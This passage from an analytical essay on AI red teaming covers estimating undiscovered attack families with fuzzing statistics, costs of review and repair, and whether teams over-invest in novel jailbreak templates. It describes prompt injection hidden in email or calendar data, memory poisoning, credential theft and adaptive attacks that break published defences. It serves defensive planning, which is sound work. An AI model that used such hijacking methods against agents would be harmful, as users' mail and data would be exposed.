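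Judging errors also matter more as real successes become rarer. Suppose an attack works 0.05% of the time, and the judge wrongly reports success in 1% of failures (the 1% is invented). 100,000 attempts would produce about 50 real successes and 1,000 false ones, so about 95% of the reported successes would be wrong. With GPT-5.6, the only human attack from the competition that appeared to succeed turned out to be a grading error.

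People then have to work out what the real successes mean. In about three hours, Dheekonda and colleagues' automated test of Llama Scout produced 232 findings that their software classed as critical. If a specialist spent half an hour on each (an invented figure), reviewing them would take almost three working weeks.

Rushing the review is risky too, because a reviewer may dismiss flaws that further analysis would show to be exploitable. OpenAI describes how CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found flaws in one of OpenAI's agents but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

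Repair is often the slowest step. Hu and colleagues simulated repair by repeatedly training a target to refuse the attacks they had found, then retraining the attacker on the new target. After two rounds, the attacker's success rate fell only from 48.4% to 39.4%. If the email assistant's developer can fix two attack families a week and the team finds ten (invented figures), finding an eleventh doesn't help users. The team should then move people from finding attacks to fixing them and checking the fixes.

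### Estimating what is left to find

For decades, software testers have had to decide when to stop. Many use **fuzzing**, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which make it fail. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* says that from a security standpoint the only right answer to how long to fuzz is "indefinitely", but that a business may stop earlier because machines, triage and repairs cost money. To judge whether more fuzzing is worth the money, a team needs to estimate how much more it would find.

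Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a solution from ecologists, who want to know how many species they have missed in a forest. It relies on the **Good–Turing estimate**, which I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If a team has n successes and f₁ of them belong to families it has seen exactly once, the chance that the next success belongs to a new family is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

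A red team can use the attack families it has seen only once to estimate how often further successes will belong to new families. If 6 of its 200 successes belong to families seen once, about 3% of further successes should belong to new ones. This is because, if the team removed one success at random, its family would be missing from the rest of the collection only if that family had appeared once, which happens 3% of the time.

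The team can use this rate to estimate how much work it will take to find the next family. At 3%, it should expect to need about 33 more successes. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success takes 15 minutes to review (invented figures), that means roughly 1,700 attempts and eight hours of review. The team can compare this work with the value of what it would learn. The 3% estimate is based on a count of only six, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as high.

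A team with no successes can count kinds of behaviour instead. Suppose that in 1,000 failed attempts, the email assistant sometimes ignored the hidden instruction, sometimes warned the user, and showed two other kinds of behaviour once each. The chance that the next attempt produces a new kind of behaviour is then about 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. A first successful attack would be a new kind of behaviour, so its chance should be no higher than that. Böhme uses the same reasoning to estimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities.

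The estimate depends on how the team defines a family. It will be close to 100% if every wording counts as its own family, because nearly every success will be new, and zero if all hidden instructions count as one family. The team should settle the definition before it starts counting, perhaps by grouping attacks that the same fix would stop.

Redirecting effort also biases the estimate, which assumes that the way of choosing tests stays the same. Böhme checked the estimate on six programs with AFL, a fuzzer that builds new tests from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates were reasonably accurate despite this bias, and they improved with more tests.

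That is only partly reassuring for a red team, because Thompson sampling with success as its reward concentrates on whatever works rather than on whatever is new, as AFL does. Families seen once may then become rare because the team has stopped looking for them. To avoid this, the team could choose one attempt in ten at random (the share is a guess) and calculate the estimate from those attempts alone.

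### The rising cost of each new find

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the returns from a search diminish. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They then simulated adding machines by scaling the recorded times, so that doubling the number of machines halved every time. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so real searches would do somewhat worse.

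In a study of fuzzing, doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws, but finding each additional flaw in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. Reid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, a set of notes on the study, quotes its comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder.

Suppose a red team finds four families of attack on the email assistant in one week on one machine, and finds one more each time it doubles the total machine time (invented figures). Finding ten families would take 64 machine-weeks, half of them spent on the tenth. At $500 a machine-week, the fifth family costs $500 and the tenth costs $16,000. Each new family costs as much as all the machine time before it, so the team should stop when another family is no longer worth that much.

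The same law also helps defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding flaws, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find even five that Google had missed. Any flaw the defender finds but *doesn't* fix takes an attacker little computing power to find again.

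This evidence comes from fuzzing programs to find crashes, so there is no reason to expect the exact curve to hold for prompts. A model like GPT-Red also improves as it trains, whereas Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers whose methods stayed fixed. The general pattern probably still applies to a red team that keeps using one tool on one product, because it finds the easy weaknesses first.

### A different attacker's search

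Both the Good–Turing estimate and Böhme and Falk's law describe only the team's own search. The 3% is the chance that the team's next success, using its present tools and habits, will belong to a new family. It doesn't measure what an attacker with other methods would find. If the team has tested only hidden instructions, the estimate leaves out candidate D, the stolen credential, however many attempts the team has made.

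When a search stops finding new attacks, there may still be more to find. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones. A team with only GPT-5.5 might reasonably have concluded from the plateau that there was little left to find.

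Even attackers using similar methods may find different flaws. *Empirical analysis and modeling of black box mutational fuzzing* (2016) studied 60,000 fuzzing runs that produced 4,000 crashes from 363 distinct bugs. Its model has a long tail of bugs that any one run is unlikely to find. This helps explain why software makers, friendly researchers and criminals tend to find different bugs. A team can fix everything it found and still leave many bugs that someone else could find by chance.

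When a search stops finding new attacks, the team should change the search before it stops testing the product. Microsoft suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year. For the email assistant, the team could try a different attacking model, a tester who hasn't seen the earlier attacks, or another route into the mailbox. Each search needs its own count of attack families seen only once. If several different searches have all stopped finding new attacks, and they cover the attackers the team is worried about, the team has a much better reason to stop testing until the next update.

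## Does current practice spend too much on novel templates?

A red team whose search has stopped finding anything can write new templates or imitate a different attacker who uses a different way in. Critics say that AI red teaming mostly writes new templates and seldom imitates anyone who might attack a real product. They are largely right about academic papers. Public benchmarks have almost the opposite problem, because people keep using the same attacks after developers have trained models to resist them. The criticism applies somewhat to commercial tools and only a little to Microsoft's account of its own testing.

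### What counts as new

The debate often treats every new attack as the same kind of novelty. For the email assistant, an attack could be new in at least four ways:

| What is new | Example | What a success tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Template | A new pattern of words for instructions hidden in email | Defences against earlier patterns don't cover this one |
| Family | Corrupting the notes the assistant keeps between sessions | The assistant has a kind of weakness nobody had tested |
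| Route | Hidden instructions in calendar invitations | Protection for email doesn't extend to the calendar |
| Attacker | An employee who can reach the stored credential | The developer had planned only for outsiders |

Developers usually learn the least from a new template, because a fix that stops the rest of its attack family, such as a confirmation step before each outgoing message, will often stop the new template too. A dishonest employee, however, would bypass that step.

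While a researcher needs a template that nobody has published, a thief can use any template that this assistant's developer hasn't dealt with. An old template with a few changes may be enough.

### Academic papers

In May 2025, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote that conference papers on red teaming "do not, in aggregate, prioritize the right research problems". They say researchers are submitting more and more risk categories, datasets and attack methods to the main machine learning conferences. They would rather researchers test whether realistic attackers can make a product break its own safety rules while its provider monitors users and bans accounts.

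They argue that the harm an output does depends on the product. A model that helps novelists may need to write things that would be unacceptable from one that teaches children maths. Using a template to get such content out of a bare model therefore doesn't show that any product is unsafe. They add that the more difficult single-message jailbreaks seem to be isolated faults that a developer can patch quickly.

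Wang and colleagues don't count the papers they criticise, but Sinha and colleagues found that none of the 99 AI papers in their comparison reported scanning or vulnerability analysis, in addition to the missing pre-engagement stage. Scanning means finding out what a target exposes, and vulnerability analysis means working out which of those parts are weak. A team that skips both chooses its attack before learning much about its target.

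Adversa AI, a security vendor, summarized the underlying review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), which breaks down the 99 AI papers by what they attacked. In 93 of them, researchers looked only at direct prompt attacks. About 5% covered the databases from which models retrieve documents, 1% covered training data, and none covered the infrastructure on which models run. Attackers have since done much of their most serious damage through that infrastructure, by stealing credentials from the software around the model. The summary also puts jailbreaking at 85%, without explaining how that fits with 93 out of 99.

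These counts are strong evidence about what researchers had published by 2025, the date of the review, but weak evidence about how a company's red team spends its time. Someone writing a paper about a new attack often has no client to agree a scope with, and would have little reason to describe the planning if they did. The review also predates many of the attacks on AI gateways.

Another of Sinha and colleagues' complaints is harder to explain away. They report criticism that jailbreak researchers ignore easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search, and pursue small gains in success rate instead of asking what difference the attack would make. To see how little such a gain can matter, compare a template that works 60% of the time with one that works 70% of the time (invented figures). For an attacker who can make five independent attempts, the chances of at least one success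 are

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.990 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.3^5 \approx 0.998$$

A ten-point improvement in a results table is worth less than one point to the attacker.

### Why researchers keep writing templates

Rando complains in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that jailbreaks are becoming "a new ImageNet competition". For years, computer vision researchers competed for the highest score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Jailbreak researchers can compete in the same way, by running a new method and several older ones on a standard set of harmful requests and comparing their success rates.

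A realistic test of a product is much harder to publish. The researcher may need the company's permission and a convincing copy of the environment the product runs in, and nobody else's result will be directly comparable. If the test finds nothing, it may not lead to a paper.

The literature largely fits these incentives. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. They observe that nearly all developers of automated methods specify the harmful requests in advance and vary the algorithm, so any improvement counts as a success for the algorithm. Their review excluded papers that offered only fixed jailbreak templates, so the full literature probably leans even further towards new ways of writing attacks.

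The success rates may also be less comparable than they look. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that poor evaluation has often held back progress on attacks and defences even for "toy" problems, such as making classifiers resist tiny changes to their input. They think language models have made this worse.

Rando advises researchers to avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. One reply Rando collected was that people are poor judges of their own work's impact and tend to think theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. That seems right, because the rule won't change much if researchers grant their own exceptions. Reviewers could ask whether the new attack reveals a weakness that existing attacks would miss even when adapted to the target.

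### Benchmarks that have stopped working

If nobody wrote new attacks, red teams would have to rely on published ones, which become less informative once developers have trained models to resist them. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an example from January 2025. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with four simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In each test, an agent works on a task for its user and comes across a malicious instruction in the data it reads.

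The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time. They measured this on tasks they hadn't used while developing the attacks, so the 81% isn't just a result of tuning to the test. The new attacks also worked in the three settings they weren't designed for.

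A team that relied on the benchmark's own attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of seven.

Developers of defences have made the same mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two prompt-injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

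Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. They think researchers now test language model defences less well than they tested image defences a decade ago, because so many reuse a fixed set of old prompts or run a standard attack unchanged.

A benchmark can also cover too narrow a range of harms. CAISI added tests for three harms that AgentDojo had left out: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. The tests used an existing family of attacks for these new goals, and the agent frequently complied with all three.

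The averages also hid large differences between goals. Across five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt and 80% of the time with 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some goals must have been much harder than others. CAISI's breakdown confirms this, and the team notes that a low success rate for a very damaging goal can still be a serious problem.

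Fixed benchmarks are still useful for comparing models and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. Wang and colleagues concede that judging each product by its own policy reveals little about the risks AI poses to society as a whole, and researchers would need a shared definition of harm to study those. But a low score on an old benchmark is not evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

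### Adapting an attack or inventing one

The results from CAISI and from Nasr and colleagues are the best evidence against the critics, but they support a particular kind of new attack. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough if applied carefully to the defence in question. When they tested defences that add instructions to the prompt, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defence. A red team facing those defences would have gained far more from working a few more days on an old family of attacks than from building a new one.

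CAISI's attacks were new to the benchmark and built for one model. Like the old attacks, they involved an outsider attacking through data that an agent reads. For the email team, they are much closer to candidate B, the hidden instruction tailored to this assistant, than to a new jailbreak announced in a paper.

The criticism that red teams spend too much time on novel templates should therefore be limited to attacks invented for their own sake, which may only add to a list that developers will soon train against. Adapting an existing attack tests whether a specific defence works. A log of a red team's hours might not separate the two activities, since both involve rewriting prompts.

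Nasr and colleagues' results are less useful for predicting how much harm attackers will do. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas a real product may combine several with monitoring and bans. One standard method for optimising text strings makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a 20-token string, and any email provider should notice a stranger making that many.

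However, people broke the defences too. Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition whose 500-plus participants together succeeded in every scenario, with 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another. Breaking these defences evidently doesn't require a lot of computing power, though 500 people competing for a prize may be more persistent than most real attackers.

This disagreement affects Wang and colleagues' claim that developers can quickly patch difficult single-message jailbreaks. Developers can patch a reported wording, but evidence from adaptive attacks suggests that another wording will often work. Patching still helps if attackers take much longer to find each new wording than developers take to block it. Nasr and colleagues leave the question of how much effort finding one takes to future work, so their results don't show whether this condition holds.

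For the email assistant, the evidence on adaptive attacks may even be a reason to test less. After seeing CAISI's 11% and 81% results, the team might raise its estimate of the chance that B's weakness exists from 20% to 80%. Using the earlier invented figures, a perfect test of B would then cost $60,000 but be worth only $40,000, so the team should pay for the fix without running the test.

### Commercial and open-source tools

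Many teams use whichever templates their tool supports. CSET describes the technical features of a red-teaming tool, such as the kinds of data it handles and how much it automates, as "a built-in threat model". A tool that can only send text to a chatbot covers only attacks by the chatbot's user. A team that runs it against the email assistant limits itself to those attacks, perhaps without noticing, and will find nothing about planted instructions or stolen credentials.

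Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that open-source AI red-teaming tools were largely research code without regular maintenance. The tools focused on the model and ignored most of the software around it. But cybersecurity testers have many mature tools, which they use to check for easy weaknesses first because real attackers also start there. Sinha and colleagues knew of commercial AI tools in development but couldn't say how widely companies used them.

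Tools have improved since then, but the number of attacks is still easy to advertise. A toolkit like Dreadnode's can produce many variants of a few attack families.

Reviewing results takes far more work than writing variants, so a team whose tool supplies the templates may still spend too much time on them. The team could limit the waste by capping how many successes from each template family go to a human reviewer, and by spending the time saved on an attack route the tool doesn't support.

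### How laboratories choose

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team starts with what a system can do, where people use it and what harm an attack could cause, and then looks for attacks. Their second lesson is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system", and they generally recommend simple attacks and attention to the whole system. Their third is that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark covers only harms that somebody has already defined.

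The products they tested fit this approach. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products tested since 2021 were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three-quarters were therefore not bare models, while almost all the academic papers in Sinha and colleagues' comparison were about direct prompt attacks.

The breakdown counts products rather than hours, though, so a team with the same breakdown could still spend all its time trying jailbreaks on copilots. Microsoft also chose which lessons to publish. Its account is good evidence that a large laboratory can choose attacks by their likely impact, but not that most laboratories do.

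Microsoft has since put money into finding different testers. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) announces a network of outside specialists who can join its tests, and gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft reasons that many of the most serious failures take specialist knowledge to find, or familiarity with a language or region that no internal team fully covers. A chemist or a native speaker of Tamil is more likely than another prompt expert to find a new family of attacks. But Microsoft has put no conditions on the gifts, so some of the money may well fund more jailbreak papers.

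OpenAI has automated much of the search for new wordings with GPT-Red, but its rules restrict indirect attacks to places an outsider could reach. In terms of the four kinds of novelty, OpenAI puts a lot of effort into new templates but keeps the route realistic. This seems defensible for a company that trains its models on the results.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend that teams with people from several disciplines red-team both the model and, throughout development, the whole system. A laboratory that follows this advice will still write templates for the model. How much of the work should go into templates depends largely on what the testers are asked to do.

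Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter, starting with five sets that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For each version, an attacking model produced 100 attacks and refined them against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500.

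The attacking model succeeded more often when its instructions named the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when the instructions contained examples of harm, and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

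Some of these results are less certain than the number of attacks suggests. The researchers varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the length, examples and definitions came with the five original texts. With only five texts, it is hard to separate the effect of a definition from the effects of other differences between the organisations' instructions. The attackers were models, so human testers might respond differently. A higher success rate also doesn't mean the attacks found more kinds of weakness.

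The study does show that the person who writes the instructions affects the result. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". If the email team's instructions say to find new jailbreaks, its testers will write templates, and their failure to report an exposed credential won't show that none was exposed. The instructions could instead ask testers to get a user's mail to a stranger by any means an outsider could use. That one-sentence change would probably shift more effort away from templates than criticizing them would.

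### Attacks nobody has used yet

Realistic testing covers only what attackers already do, so a team that relies on it will always test new methods after attackers have started using them. Some methods may spread faster than developers can respond.

A large competition gives this worry some support. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations, possibly because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round, so a team that tests several models should probably develop its attacks on the most resistant.

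But an attack that can spread may not. Google's web scan found no significant use of the stronger data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and attackers ignore most published software flaws. The argument also supports only some new attacks. It justifies looking for new families that work on many models, but gives little reason to write a thirtieth template in a well-known family.

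Catastrophic misuse is a stronger reason to test attacks before anyone uses them. Wang and colleagues note that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may be more serious than a hundred minor policy violations. If the first successful attack could kill thousands of people, waiting for evidence from incidents would be indefensible. For most other harms, Wang and colleagues think a provider can prevent much of the damage after its safeguards fail, by detecting misuse, banning the user and patching the fault.

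A reasonable rule is that searching for unfamiliar attacks before release is most valuable when a later response would come too late. A model that might help build a weapon clearly meets this condition. An email assistant that might forward a password partly meets it, because nobody can recall the password once it is sent, but a quick patch could still protect most users. A chatbot that can be talked into writing rude poems doesn't meet it.

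Even for catastrophic misuse, a new template isn't always worth finding. A developer who already knows of one universal jailbreak learns little from another that works in the same way, except when checking a fix. They may learn more by testing a new kind of attacker. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned suggest that an attacker's skill is now a weak guide to risk, so a developer who has planned only for experts might test what a novice can do with a capable model and several weeks.

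Sinha and colleagues' position is compatible with all of this. They accept speculative threat models as a way to discover emerging techniques, especially for researchers, as long as the threat model is thorough and grounded in reality and the testers stick to it. The email team's memory-poisoning test would meet these conditions even if no attacker had ever tried the attack, because the team can say who would do it, what they would gain and how they would get in. Many jailbreak papers would not meet them, because the researchers never say who the attacker is.

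### Data that would settle the question

The criticism is about how people spend their time, but most of the evidence is about what they publish. A red team could fairly easily collect better evidence by recording its hours under the four kinds of novelty, with separate entries for adapting known attacks and repeating old tests. If several companies shared these totals, people could at least debate the actual proportions.

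The next step is to measure the delay between an attack's publication and its first known use. Researchers could list published attacks by date and search incident reports and providers' logs for each attack family. They would have to include attacks with no known use and account for how long ago each was published, since a month without use is much weaker evidence of a long delay than three years. They should also treat each measured delay as a maximum, because the first sighting may come long after the first use. If the typical delay is a few weeks, red teams should test new templates as they appear, but if it is several years, they can usually wait for signs that attackers are interested.

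A developer could also compare its red team's findings with later attacks. Suppose a team found 40 attack families in a year, attackers used 10 families the following year, and 6 were on both lists. The team would have anticipated 60% of the families attackers used, but only 15% of its findings would have turned up in real attacks. Calculating these figures separately for each kind of novelty would test the critics' charge directly. If new routes turned up in real attacks far more often than new templates did, the critics would have a much stronger case.

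This comparison can undervalue the red team's most useful findings. Once a developer fixes a weakness, attackers can no longer exploit it, so the finding may never appear in an incident. The developer should therefore search its logs for attacks that its defences blocked and count those as well as the successful ones. It should also note which findings had already been published, because attackers may have read the same papers as the red team.

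An experiment would avoid some of these problems. A company could randomly split its testers into two groups and give both the same product and the same number of hours. One group would write new templates, while the other would imitate attackers described in a few written profiles. Engineers would then decide which weaknesses to fix without knowing which group had found them. A single trial might only show which group had the better testers, so several companies would need to run the experiment. The experiment also couldn't measure protection against attacks that are still years away, which defenders of novelty say is the main benefit of new templates.
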